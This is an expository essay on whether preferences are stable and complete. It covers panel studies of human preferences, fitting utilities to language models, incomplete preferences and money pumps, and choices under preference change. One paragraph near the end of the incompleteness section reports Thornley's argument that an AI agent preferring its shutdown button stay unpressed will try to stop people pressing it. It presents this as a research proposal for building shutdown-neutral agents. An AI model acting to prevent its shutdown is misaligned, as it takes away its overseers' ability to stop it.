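Some measures of preference do not even preserve how people rank relative to one another over time. In *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences*, Chuang and Schechter (2015) followed people in rural Paraguay for almost a decade. Their answers to survey questions about social preferences were quite stable, but their choices in experiments on risk, time and social preferences were not. For risk aversion, the correlation over time was close to zero and fairly precisely estimated, so knowing which villagers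 had been cautious in an early experiment was little help in predicting which would be cautious in a later one.

This does not mean that the villagers' attitudes to risk had changed completely, because the experiments may have measured those attitudes badly. Suppose each score is the sum of a lasting attitude and a random error that differs from session to session. If attitudes and errors vary by the same amount across people, the correlation between two sessions is

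variance of attitudes / (variance of attitudes + variance of errors) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5,

even if nobody has changed. Researchers can estimate the size of the error by repeating the experiment after a day or so, when attitudes have had little time to change. If the scores correlate at 0.5 after a day and at 0.4 after ten years, the attitudes themselves correlate at about 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 over the decade. If the correlation after a day is already near zero, researchers can learn almost nothing about change from the ten-year figure.

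Stable survey answers are ambiguous too. A woman who thinks of herself as generous may keep describing herself that way after she has stopped giving anything away.

*Measuring Time and Risk Preferences*, a working paper on two choice tasks, reports that the tasks are highly reliable and describes people's attitudes to risk and delay as "remarkably stable over time". The difference from the Paraguay results may be due as much to the tasks as to the people. *Stability of risk preferences in the presence of misclassification* (2012) uses a German household survey and a statistical model that allows for respondents who put themselves in the wrong category. After correcting for these errors, it finds risk preferences "relatively stable but far from constant". If the model describes misreporting correctly, some of the change is real.

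Measured patience is also only partly stable. Over two years, Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, gave around 1,400 people choices between earlier and later payments of real money. The group's overall pattern of choices did not change, and individuals' choices at different times were highly correlated by the standards of earlier work, but some individuals were unstable. A group average can hide these individual changes because increases in some people's patience can offset decreases in others'.

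Meier and Sprenger also linked the choices to tax records and found no correlation between instability and people's recorded circumstances or changes in them. If people who had lost income had become less patient, the natural explanation would have been a changed derived preference, because they needed the money sooner. The lack of correlation counts against that kind of explanation, but the unstable people may have answered at random, changed their beliefs about something that tax records do not cover, or come to care less about the future. Researchers would need to know much more about what these people believed before they could attribute the change to a final preference.

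### Lasting change and fluctuation

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey used three rounds of a survey to separate lasting change from fluctuation around a settled level, which researchers cannot do with only two rounds.

Suppose a woman rates her support for a policy at 6 out of 7 in the first round of a survey and at 2 in the second. If she has changed her mind for good, her third answer should be about 2. If she has a settled view and her answers merely vary around it, the first two answers predict the third equally well, and the third should on average be about 4, halfway between them. Researchers can check, across many people, whether the second answer predicts the third better than the first does.

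Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in the General Social Survey. The survey interviewed the same Americans three times, two years apart, in panels running from 2006 to 2014. Results varied by question, but overall they fitted settled levels better than lasting change. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and on questions about high-profile issues and public behaviour.

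Two rounds of the same survey would have made people look much more changeable than they are. However, some fluctuation is real. A frightening news story may make someone prefer stricter policing for a month before her old preference returns. The test groups such short-lived changes with careless answers. When a change lasts, the test also doesn't distinguish between changes in derived and final preferences. People hear new arguments about high-profile issues and see their friends' attitudes shift, so they may have learned something or come to care about different things.

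### What people report about their own preferences

When behaviour doesn't show what caused a change, researchers might ask people about it. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson did something similar in *The End of History Illusion* (2013). They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some described themselves ten years earlier, and others predicted what they would be like ten years later. At every age, those looking back reported more change than those looking ahead predicted. In one experiment, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform today.

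Comparing memories with forecasts has two weaknesses. People may exaggerate how much they have changed, and a forecast of no change may be reasonable. For example, a woman might rate her love of adventure at 5 and think it is equally likely to be 3 or 7 in ten years. Her best single guess is 5, which looks like a forecast of no change even though she is certain she will change. The concert prices avoid the second problem, because if she expects her taste in music to change in any direction, she should offer less for a distant concert by her current favourite.

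These surveys provide evidence on whether people foresee changes in their rankings, but they do not distinguish between kinds of change. For example, someone who has stopped liking a band may have tired of the music, or may have gone to its concerts only to meet people.

Experiments by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues make self-reports harder to rely on. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing features, such as earrings, that only the rejected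 face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

People sometimes accept reversals of their moral opinions too, so weak preferences between similar faces do not fully explain the effect. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gave 160 people a questionnaire on moral principles and current issues, and secretly reversed the wording of two statements after people had rated them. When participants read the statements aloud and discussed their ratings, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed position, and many argued for it.

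The reasons people gave for the swapped choices could not have caused those choices. A participant who says she prefers a policy because it will reduce crime may therefore have made up that reason on the spot, so researchers cannot safely conclude that her preference comes from a preference for less crime. Even if she invented the reason, she may still have had a preference to begin with, since she may have chosen for good reasons and then forgotten them.

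False feedback can also influence later choices. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people the same pairs of faces again and found that they more often chose the face they had earlier rejected but believed they had chosen. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which surveys this and related research, reports that choosing changes preferences mostly when the original preference is weak or uncertain. One explanation for the changed choices is that a participant infers from her supposed choice that she must like the face. If so, she chooses it because of a false belief about her own preference, and she should return to her old choice when the experimenter reveals the trick. If she still prefers the new face after that, her taste itself has probably changed.

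Preferences can seem to change even when almost no time passes. Kanwal and Tran recall that people favour a medical treatment more when doctors describe its results in terms of survival rather than mortality, although the probabilities are identical. People also express different preferences when they choose between options, rate them or put prices on them. These differences could be measurement errors if each person has one ranking, or each method could have produced a different preference if people often form preferences while answering. Repeating the questions will not settle which explanation is right, because any comparison between two methods already assumes something about whether they measure the same thing.

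### Unstable moral judgments

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how people's moral judgments vary over days and how this variation affects AI systems that learn from those judgments. They asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and drinking before the diagnosis. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over as long as two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled to make the repeats hard to recognise. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

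On average, these participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair of patients between 6 and 20 per cent of the time. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. They changed their answers more often when the features were evenly divided, and when their choices suggested that they were weighing many features.

People near indifference may choose almost at random, which could produce the whole pattern, but so could a change of view. Suppose a participant gives one patient's children 10 points and the other patient's extra years of life 9. If she then decides that children should count for 2 points less, she will reverse her choice. The same change will probably make no difference where seven features favour the same patient.

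To look for changes of this kind, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each participant's choices in each session, then compared how the same participant's models from two sessions would decide 10,000 new pairs. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). Sixty choices give only rough estimates of eight weights, so even a participant who never changed would produce somewhat different models. But a constant rate of careless answers would not make agreement fall with time, so either some participants' weights drifted or their way of answering did, for example because they grew tired of the task.

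Keswani and colleagues then split participants at the median on each kind of stability. The 147 who were stable in both their answers and their fitted models relied increasingly on the features that mattered most to them. They may have been saving effort, in which case their earlier choices are better evidence of what they value. They may instead have worked out what they cared about, as in the value refinement that London and Mohseni describe, which would make their later choices better evidence.

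The 153 participants who were unstable in both respects used many features throughout and changed the weights most. The researchers point out that their cumulative measure of these changes rose strongly over the sessions, but it adds up the size of every change, so it could not have fallen. The smaller rise in other participants' totals is better evidence.

This instability made the participants harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network for each participant, which learned to score patients from that participant's choices. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both. The researchers also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on choices pooled from all participants. The gap was only 5 points for GPT-2, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group.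 When the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the unstable group grew with the number of choices since training. This trend was clear for three of the four training sessions. Random answers would have raised the error rate without making it grow, so the growth is further evidence of drift.

Developers who treat all inconsistency as noise will average away real changes of mind, but always trusting the latest answer may train a system to reproduce choices people made because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot distinguish noise from real change, and they recommend collecting people's reasons as well. Choice blindness limits how much those reasons can help. The repeated pairs offer another check. If participants contradict themselves as often within a session as between sessions, there is no sign that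 their preferences changed in the days between. But the main stability measure combines repeats within and between sessions. The descriptions of the patients never changed, which rules out one source of new information, but a participant may have changed her assumptions about, for example, whether a heavy drinker would drink again. The study therefore does not separate derived preferences from final ones.

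### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, learn from a large body of text how to continue a passage. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times in separate conversations, so neither memory of earlier answers nor fatigue affects the results. Its learned parameters also stay the same until someone trains it further, so the main question for a fixed model is whether its preferences hold across different wordings and situations, rather than across years.

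Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and allowed it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the outcomes in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each one. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some of them. After a first batch, a program chose pairs that it had sampled little and whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities.

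The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity. The utility of x has a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, this gives Φ(1), or about 84 per cent. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted proportions are as close as possible to the observed ones. The means then serve as the language model's utilities, and the variances absorb its inconsistency.

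Larger and more capable models fitted this description better. When the researchers sampled three outcomes at a time, the largest models had cyclic preferences less than 1 per cent of the time. Random answers would produce cycles a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers to three pairs are cycles. The larger models' utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. In response to open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models gave the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

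This is strong evidence that the answers follow an order, but the order could have little to do with values. For example, a program that always preferred the longer description would have no cycles. The open questions help to rule out such superficial explanations, because the model answers them in its own words. The evidence for completeness is weaker, because the models had to choose an outcome even if they could not compare the options. Mazeika and colleagues used the models' decisiveness and consistency as a proxy for completeness, and acknowledged that decisiveness alone does not show that the preferences are coherent.

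They also ran a test directly relevant to derived preferences. In one of its 20 scenarios, Bob has a 70 per cent chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20 per cent chance if he does not, and otherwise he burns out and leaves. If promotion has a value of 1 and burnout 0, someone who cares only about how things end should value Bob's working hard at 0.7 and his not working hard at 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better, and the fit disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. The larger models therefore ranked the starting points much as an agent would if its preferences between them derived from its preferences about the endings. None of the human studies above includes such a test. The test measures how a model's preferences fit together at one time, so it doesn't show which of them would change if the model learned something new.

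### Rewording, order and context

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities depended on how they asked the questions. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, in seven languages, with typing errors and altered punctuation, with different phrasings of the question, and with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" instead of "A" and "B". They also placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated programming work. The utilities correlated strongly across these versions and did not drift much as the programming text grew longer.

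A model's utilities in two languages can correlate highly even when many of its preferences reverse. Suppose four outcomes have utilities of 0, 1, 9 and 10 in one language and 1, 0, 10 and 9 in another. The correlation is about 0.98, but the model's preference reverses for two of the six pairs. When outcomes range from a coffee mug to a global catastrophe, the correlation depends mostly on differences that would appear in any sensible ranking.

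Averaging over the two orders in which a pair of outcomes can be presented can also hide instability. If a model always chooses whichever outcome comes first, it will choose each outcome half the time, and the fitted utilities will make it look indifferent. Averaging is a reasonable way to estimate an underlying preference, if there is one, but someone who asks the model only once will get an answer that depends on the order.

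Later researchers have found considerable sensitivity of this kind. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) cites studies in which models' choices varied with the order of the options, how the models were questioned, how the task was presented, and the persona the model was told to play. It also cites studies in which models' stated preferences did not reliably predict what they did afterwards. The consistency in *Utility Engineering* may therefore hold mainly across versions of one kind of question.

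### Separating preferences from decision errors

A model may also act against its preferences because it plans badly. A model that contributes little to a shared fund may care little about others, or may fail to see that contributing would pay off later. Abels and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by estimating preferences and errors together. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B in three games with a partner who followed a fixed rule that the model knew. In each round the model chose a number from 0 to 10. The games involved contributing to a public good, contributing to prevent a possible loss, and drawing on a resource that could run out.

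The researchers described the value of an outcome, up to a constant factor, as

U = m × [(1 − a) × X + a × Y] − q × |X − Y| + e × E,

where X is the model's own earnings, Y its partner's earnings and E the effect on the environment. The weight m measures concern for money, a is the share of that concern that goes to the partner, q measures dislike of inequality and e concern for the environment. They combined this with parameters for several kinds of imperfect choice, such as looking only one round ahead, giving less weight to later rounds, repeating the previous action and choosing at random.

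One parameter, β, determines how reliably the model picks actions with higher values. If one of two actions is worth 0.2 more than the other and β is 5, the odds of choosing it are exp(0.2 × 5), or about 2.7 to 1. A difference of 0.1 with a β of 10 gives the same odds, so choices alone cannot distinguish a strong preference with a low β from a weak one with a high β. Abels and colleagues therefore require m, e and the size of q to add up to 1, which fixes the scale by convention, much as choosing a unit does for any utility function.

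The researchers also gave the models 15 sets of simpler choices, most of them adapted from established tests for people, and compared the results with those from the games. Without a persona, all three models gave about equal weight to their own money and their partner's in the simpler choices, but in every game they put almost all of that weight on their own. They also gave the environment less weight in the games.

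Poor planning cannot be the whole explanation, because the models earned more for themselves than the simple choices had predicted even in the last round of a game, when there was nothing left to plan for. But the models may have interpreted the games as contests to win. That interpretation would then explain why they gave less weight to the partner's payoff, and the difference might disappear if the instructions presented the same payoffs differently.

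Behaviour was more consistent from one game to another. Preferences and error parameters fitted to one game usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model planned perfectly for the preferences in its instructions. Some of what the method measured therefore carried over between situations, although the results of the simple tests often did not.

For most of the study, the researchers gave the models personas with different priorities, such as caring only about their own earnings or only about the environment. The estimated weights broadly followed the instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games and 0.83 in the simple choices. The exact weights were less reliable. Models told to care only about the environment should have had an e of 1. The average estimate was 0.985 in the game about preventing a loss but 0.423 in the game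 about the shared resource. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including that some games may not distinguish well between different weights.

A persona can thus change a model's choices immediately, without giving it any new information about the consequences of its actions. This looks like a change in final preferences, but a theorist in the tradition of Stigler and Becker could instead attribute to the model a single fixed preference for following its instructions. Each persona's preferences would then be derived from that one and would change with the instructions. The results of the games fit both descriptions, because the weights in U measure how much each outcome affects a model's choices, not why it does.

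Even separating preferences from errors depends on assumptions. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that other combinations of preferences and errors might explain the same choices, and that their utility function includes only a few motives. They used one description of each game and one wording of each persona, so nobody yet knows how much rephrasing the instructions would change their estimates.

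## Gaps in the ranking

Someone who answers the same question differently in January and June may have had no preference on either date. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, and the people usually have to pick one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that a person who cannot compare the two answers may pick at random, and so may choose differently when she sees the same pair again. She may simply have a gap in her ranking, meaning that she neither prefers one answer to the other nor finds them equally good, but a system built to assume a complete ranking will model her as less than fully rational.

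### The small-improvement argument

A single choice cannot distinguish a gap from indifference, since a person might toss a coin in either case. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose a graduate has offers from a law firm and an orchestra and, after months of thinking about both careers, prefers neither. The law firm then offers her another £1,000 a year. She would rather be a lawyer with the extra money than without it, but she still does not prefer law to the orchestra.

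Let A be the career in law, A+ the same career with the extra £1,000, and B the career in the orchestra. The argument has four premises:

- She does not prefer A to B, or B to A.
- She prefers A+ to A.
- She does not prefer A+ to B.
- If she prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B, then she prefers A+ to B.

If she were indifferent between A and B, she would have to prefer A+ to B, because she prefers A+ to A. She does not prefer A+ to B, so she is not indifferent between A and B. She also prefers neither A nor B to the other, so her ranking has a gap. Joseph Raz called this pattern "the mark of incommensurability" in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

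The last premise follows from transitivity, which the coffee drinker who cannot taste a single grain of sugar seems to violate. The graduate might likewise miss small differences in value. Suppose she notices a difference only if it is greater than 1 point, and careers A, B and A+ are worth 0, 0.6 and 1.2 points to her. She would notice that A+ is better than A, but she would notice no difference between B and either of them. She would then seem to have a gap even though each career has a definite value for her.

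A second raise can test this explanation. If she also notices that A++, with another £1,000, is better than A+, then A++ must be worth over 2 points more than A, and no career can be within 1 point of both A and A++. So if she still has no preference between the orchestra and any of the three versions of law, a failure to notice small differences cannot explain it.

An observer can also use the test to detect gaps from an agent's behaviour, which a behaviourist might have thought impossible. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) states the test in terms of the options an agent is willing to choose. If someone improves one of these options and the agent is still willing to choose exactly the same ones, the agent has a gap between them.

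### Representing a gap with several utility functions

A single utility function cannot represent the graduate's preferences, but a set of utility functions can. For example, one function might give more weight to financial security and another to music.

| Career | Security function | Music function |
|---|---|---|
| Law (A) | 6 | 3 |
| Law with £1,000 more (A+) | 7 | 4 |
| Orchestra (B) | 4 | 8 |

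She prefers one career to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher number. Both functions put A+ above A, so she prefers A+ to A. They disagree about how B compares with each version of law, so she has no preference there. She would be indifferent between two careers only if both functions gave them equal numbers.

The set also determines the size of the gap. If each £1,000 adds or subtracts one point, she will prefer law once the firm raises its original offer by more than £5,000, because law then exceeds 8 even on the music function. She will prefer the orchestra if the firm cuts its original offer by more than £2,000, and she has no preference between these limits.

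Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of utility functions can represent any ranking of lotteries that satisfies transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, even if the ranking is incomplete. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives the first at least as much expected utility as the second.

Caspar Hare raised a disputed consequence of this method in *Take the Sugar* (2010). Suppose a friend seals the two contracts in separate envelopes, shuffles them, and adds £10 to the left one. On either function, the left envelope has the higher expected utility, because it offers the same chances of the same careers and £10 more, so the graduate should take it. Yet she knows that she would not prefer its contents if she saw inside both. She would be comparing law and £10 with the orchestra, or the orchestra and £10 with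 law, and £10 is too little to settle either comparison.

Hare thinks the graduate should take the £10. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield argue that decision theory should advise people with gaps in their rankings, since such people are everywhere, and should let her take either envelope. Their principle, Competitiveness, permits her to choose an option if she is sure that its outcome will be no worse than the alternative's. The independence axiom supports Hare, because it requires her to prefer a lottery that improves every prize. So anyone who agrees with Bales and colleagues has to give up independence as well as completeness.

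### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

The graduate may have a complete ranking without knowing what it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some gaps come from a lack of knowledge or reflection, and a person can fill such a gap only by discovering the ranking behind it. Through value refinement, she might discover that she cares more about music than she thought.

However, a person who is unsure of her own ranking can treat it like any other unknown. Suppose the graduate thinks each function in the table is equally likely to describe what she really wants, and that the functions share a common scale. Law then has an average of 4.5 and the orchestra 6, so she should choose the orchestra. If the averages had been equal, the extra £1,000 would have decided the matter. Ignorance of her ranking therefore explains why a small improvement makes no difference only if she cannot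 assign probabilities to the functions or has no common scale for them. If she has tried both jobs and still has no preference, a hidden ranking is also less likely, though still possible.

John Broome attributes these gaps to vagueness. Suppose the graduate considers a series of law jobs, each paying slightly more than the last. She clearly prefers the orchestra to the worst-paid job and the best-paid job to the orchestra, but there seems to be no exact salary at which her preference changes. Broome holds that for salaries in the middle, it is neither true nor false that law is better.

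Broome argues that a gap in which it is false that law is better and also false that the orchestra is better would need sharp edges. Suppose its upper edge were vague. For salaries near that edge, it would be false that the orchestra is better, but neither true nor false that law is better. Broome thinks this would give law the advantage and so make it better after all, which leaves no vague salaries at the edge. Since he finds a sharp edge implausible, he concludes that the whole middle region is vague. His critics can deny that this advantage is enough, because it may remain unclear whether law is better even when the orchestra is definitely not better.

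On this view, each utility function in the set is one way of making "prefers" precise. Each gives a complete ranking, but nothing about the graduate makes any one of them the correct one.

Ruth Chang, in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), argues that two things can be comparable, or "on a par", even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She thinks hard choices are not cases of vagueness, because if it is vague whether a man is bald, we can settle the question by deciding how to use the word. A graduate choosing between careers could decide how to use "better", but she would still have to work out which career to pursue.

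Chang argues that such options are comparable by starting from a pair that clearly is. The orchestra is plainly better for the graduate than law at a miserable salary, so those two options are comparable. The salary can then be raised a pound at a time until it reaches the firm's offer. Chang holds that such a small change in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, so law at the offered salary must also be comparable with the orchestra. Her premise resembles the claim that adding one grain of sand never turns a few grains into a heap. It also conflicts with the two functions in the table, which both rank the orchestra first if the firm cuts its offer by £2,001 but give different rankings from each other if the cut is £1,999.

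If Chang is right, the graduate can compare everything and still violate completeness, which allows only "better", "worse" and "equally good". A single utility function cannot represent parity, Chang's fourth relation, because one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another. It also cannot represent vagueness without adding precision that the graduate's preferences lack. She has a complete ranking for a utility function to represent only if she is ignorant of her own ranking.

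### Swapping A+ for B, and B for A

The money pump argument is the best-known argument that rational people have no gaps in their rankings. Suppose the graduate has accepted the better-paid job in law, A+. The orchestra then offers her a job, B. She has no preference between A+ and B, so she agrees to switch. The law firm then offers to take her back at the original salary, which is A. She has no preference between B and A either, so she agrees again. She now has A, although she could have kept A+, which she prefers.

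Unlike the traveller with circular preferences, who wanted to make every swap, the graduate is merely willing to make hers. She might therefore avoid the loss by luck, but she needs a rule to avoid it reliably.

Elliott Thornley proposed a rule in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The graduate may swap A+ for B, but must then refuse A, because she prefers the A+ she gave up. Refusing A does not go against her preferences, since she has none between B and A. The rule still permits most choices between unranked options, such as later returning to law at the higher salary or a better one.

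The drawback is that what she may choose depends on her past. Suppose another graduate has the same preferences but has only had an offer from the orchestra. If the law firm now offers her A, she may accept it. Both women have B, can swap it for A, and will have the same career afterwards, but only the second may swap.

The rule can also fail if she doesn't know what is coming. Suppose she gives up A+ for B, and then the orchestra closes, leaving her only A and a worse job in law. Both are worse than A+, so the rule forbids both. Petersen applies a similar idea to whole plans. When the graduate knows which offers will come, she can keep A+, swap once and stay with B, or swap twice and end with A. She rejects the plan that ends with A because she prefers the outcome of another plan, and then follows one of the other two. If there are finitely many plans and her preferences contain no cycles,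 at least one plan passes this test.

Johan Gustafsson defends completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that the rational choice at any point depends only on what can still happen. The graduate can no longer have A+, so A+ should not affect whether she may take A. If separability is correct, she may make both swaps, and her preferences allow a loss she could have foreseen and avoided. Gustafsson concludes that preferences with gaps are irrational.

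Thornley replies that an agent who follows his rule never suffers the loss. The money pump was supposed to show that gaps leave an agent worse off by her own standards, but the graduate can avoid this by remembering what she has turned down. Gustafsson therefore needs to defend separability without relying on the money pump. Separability has some appeal, since people who finish a bad meal because they have paid for it seem to give the past too much weight. But they make themselves worse off by their own standards, whereas the graduate uses her memory to avoid doing so. The money pump gives her a reason to plan, but only a weak reason to rank careers that she cannot otherwise rank.

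Thornley and Petersen also have a practical interest in gaps. Benavoli and colleagues report that Thornley showed an artificial agent will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers the button to remain unpressed. He proposes training agents to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown. Indifference would not be enough, because a slight improvement in what the agent could achieve by running longer would make it prefer later shutdown. With a gap, the agent could still have no preference after such an improvement.

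### Settling a gap and reversing a preference

Standard Bayesian decision theory assumes that people have a definite attitude to everything relevant to their decision. In a 2015 draft of *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley calls this state "opinionated equilibrium" and says that people are rarely in it. Bradley (2017) points out in *Changing Your Mind* that the assumption allows people to change their minds, but not to make up their minds about something for the first time.

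In 1995, Sven Ove Hansson represented a person's preferences by a set of preference relations, each of which is a list of comparisons. The person has a preference only if every relation in the set includes it. When she acquires a preference, which Hansson calls revision, every relation must now include it. When she loses one, which he calls contraction, at least one relation must leave it out. Hansson also models what happens when options appear or disappear.

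In *Revising incomplete attitudes* (2009), Bradley instead uses sets of probability and desirability functions. He compares a person with gaps in her ranking to a group of people who disagree, and calls its members her avatars. Each avatar has precise beliefs and desires, and the person prefers one option to another only if all her avatars do. The graduate has a security avatar and a music avatar, whose utilities are in the table.

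If she decides on the orchestra, she loses the security avatar. She now prefers B to both A and A+, and she still prefers A+ to A. In general, a person who settles a gap by losing avatars keeps every preference she had, because any preference shared by all her avatars is also shared by all those that remain.

Suppose that a year later she comes to prefer law. Before she settled the gap, she could have reached this preference by losing the music avatar. But that is now her only avatar, and it assigns 8 to the orchestra and 3 to law, so she has to reverse a preference by changing those numbers. If she had only come to doubt her choice, perhaps because two musicians she trusts disagreed about life in an orchestra, she could have reopened the gap by regaining an avatar that favours law.

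Reversing one preference can force a person to change others. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, considers a diner who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After eating at the Afghan and Chinese restaurants again, she comes to prefer the Chinese to the Afghan. She can move the Afghan restaurant to the bottom of her ranking, move the Chinese one to the top, or reverse the whole order. Moving one restaurant changes two of her three preferences, while reversing the order changes all three.

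Hansson's method rules out the full reversal because that reversal changes more than necessary. Grüne-Yanoff defends this conservatism by arguing that changing preferences takes effort, that old preferences preserve the results of past thinking, and that people need stable preferences to make plans. He allows for exceptions. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both had Pakistani chefs, the diner might have good reason to think less of both. Otherwise, conservatism leaves two possible rankings, and choosing between them requires more information, such as which restaurant she has changed her mind about.

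A gap can make a change easier. Grüne-Yanoff imagines two people who start with the diner's preferences, except that one has never compared the Afghan restaurant with the Chinese one. Both come to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Bangladeshi one, and later the Bangladeshi to the Afghan. The person with the gap can accept both changes. The other still prefers the Afghan restaurant to the Chinese one, so her preferences now form a cycle, and she must give up either that preference or her new preference for the Chinese restaurant over the Bangladeshi.

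This example depends on relaxing transitivity, since at the start the person with the gap prefers Afghan to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese but does not prefer Afghan to Chinese. Bradley's avatars cannot represent her because each avatar has a number for every restaurant. If they all ranked Afghan above Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi above Chinese, they would all rank Afghan above Chinese.

People with the same gaps and the same avatars can fill those gaps differently. One graduate may lose her security avatar and another her music avatar, and neither has to give up an earlier preference or misread what she wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such gaps "multiply resolvable", because it is undetermined which preference will fill them. A person who fills one forms a new preference rather than discovering an old one.

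People can also have the same gaps but different avatars. Suppose Ana and Ben are both undecided between law and the orchestra, and between a flat in the city and a house in a village. One of Ana's avatars wants security, and so favours law and the house, while the other wants freedom and favours the orchestra and the flat. One of Ben's avatars likes a busy life and favours law and the flat, while the other likes quiet and favours the orchestra and the house. If both settle on the orchestra by losing the avatar that favours law, Ana will also come to prefer the flat and Ben the house, even though their preferences between careers and between homes were the same before they decided.

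## Choosing when a later self will rank the outcomes differently

A graduate who settles a gap in her ranking keeps all her existing preferences, but the woman deciding whether to adopt expects to give one up if she does. She now ranks childlessness above parenthood, and if she adopts, she will reverse that ranking. Each ranking belongs to a different self, where a "self" is the woman at a particular time with the preferences she has then. Suppose her present self and the parent she would become value the two lives as follows.

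| | Parenthood | Childlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 4 | 7 |
| Parent self | 9 | 3 |

If she stays childless, she expects her utilities to remain at 4 and 7. To maximise expected utility, she needs one number for each life, but the table has two for each.

### Big decisions and transformative experiences

In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit describes a big decision as one that changes what a person cares about and cannot be undone. The person knows this when she decides, and afterwards she keeps thinking about the life she turned down. People often avoid big decisions by drifting, taking one small step after another without ever facing the whole choice.

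In *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, Randell (2023) explains L. A. Paul's distinction between two ways an experience can transform someone. Tasting a durian for the first time is an epistemic transformation, because it teaches someone what the taste is like, which they could not have known before. A divorce or a course of therapy may be a personal transformation, which changes what someone values. Becoming a parent can be both. The woman may therefore be unable to fill in the parent self's row of the table, and even if she can, she has to decide how much that row should count.

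Pettigrew treats the missing numbers like any other uncertainty. The woman can talk to parents, look at surveys and assign probabilities to the utilities she might come to have. If she thinks 12 and 6 are equally likely for parenthood, she can enter their average, 9. Filling in the numbers this way doesn't resolve the disagreement between the rows.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a famous case of disagreement between an earlier and a later self. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle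 age he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thinks she may reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man and that the older man cannot release her from it.

The nobleman's values may change no matter what he does, whereas the woman's will change only if she adopts. His ideals also concern the peasants' lives more than his own. Some answers that seem good for one case work poorly for the other.

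### Keeping to the present ranking

If only present utilities count, the woman should stay childless, since she now assigns that a utility of 7 and having a child a utility of 4, and the nobleman should give away the land. One argument for counting only present utilities is that if a person cares about her later selves, her present ranking already includes that concern, so their utilities don't need to be added.

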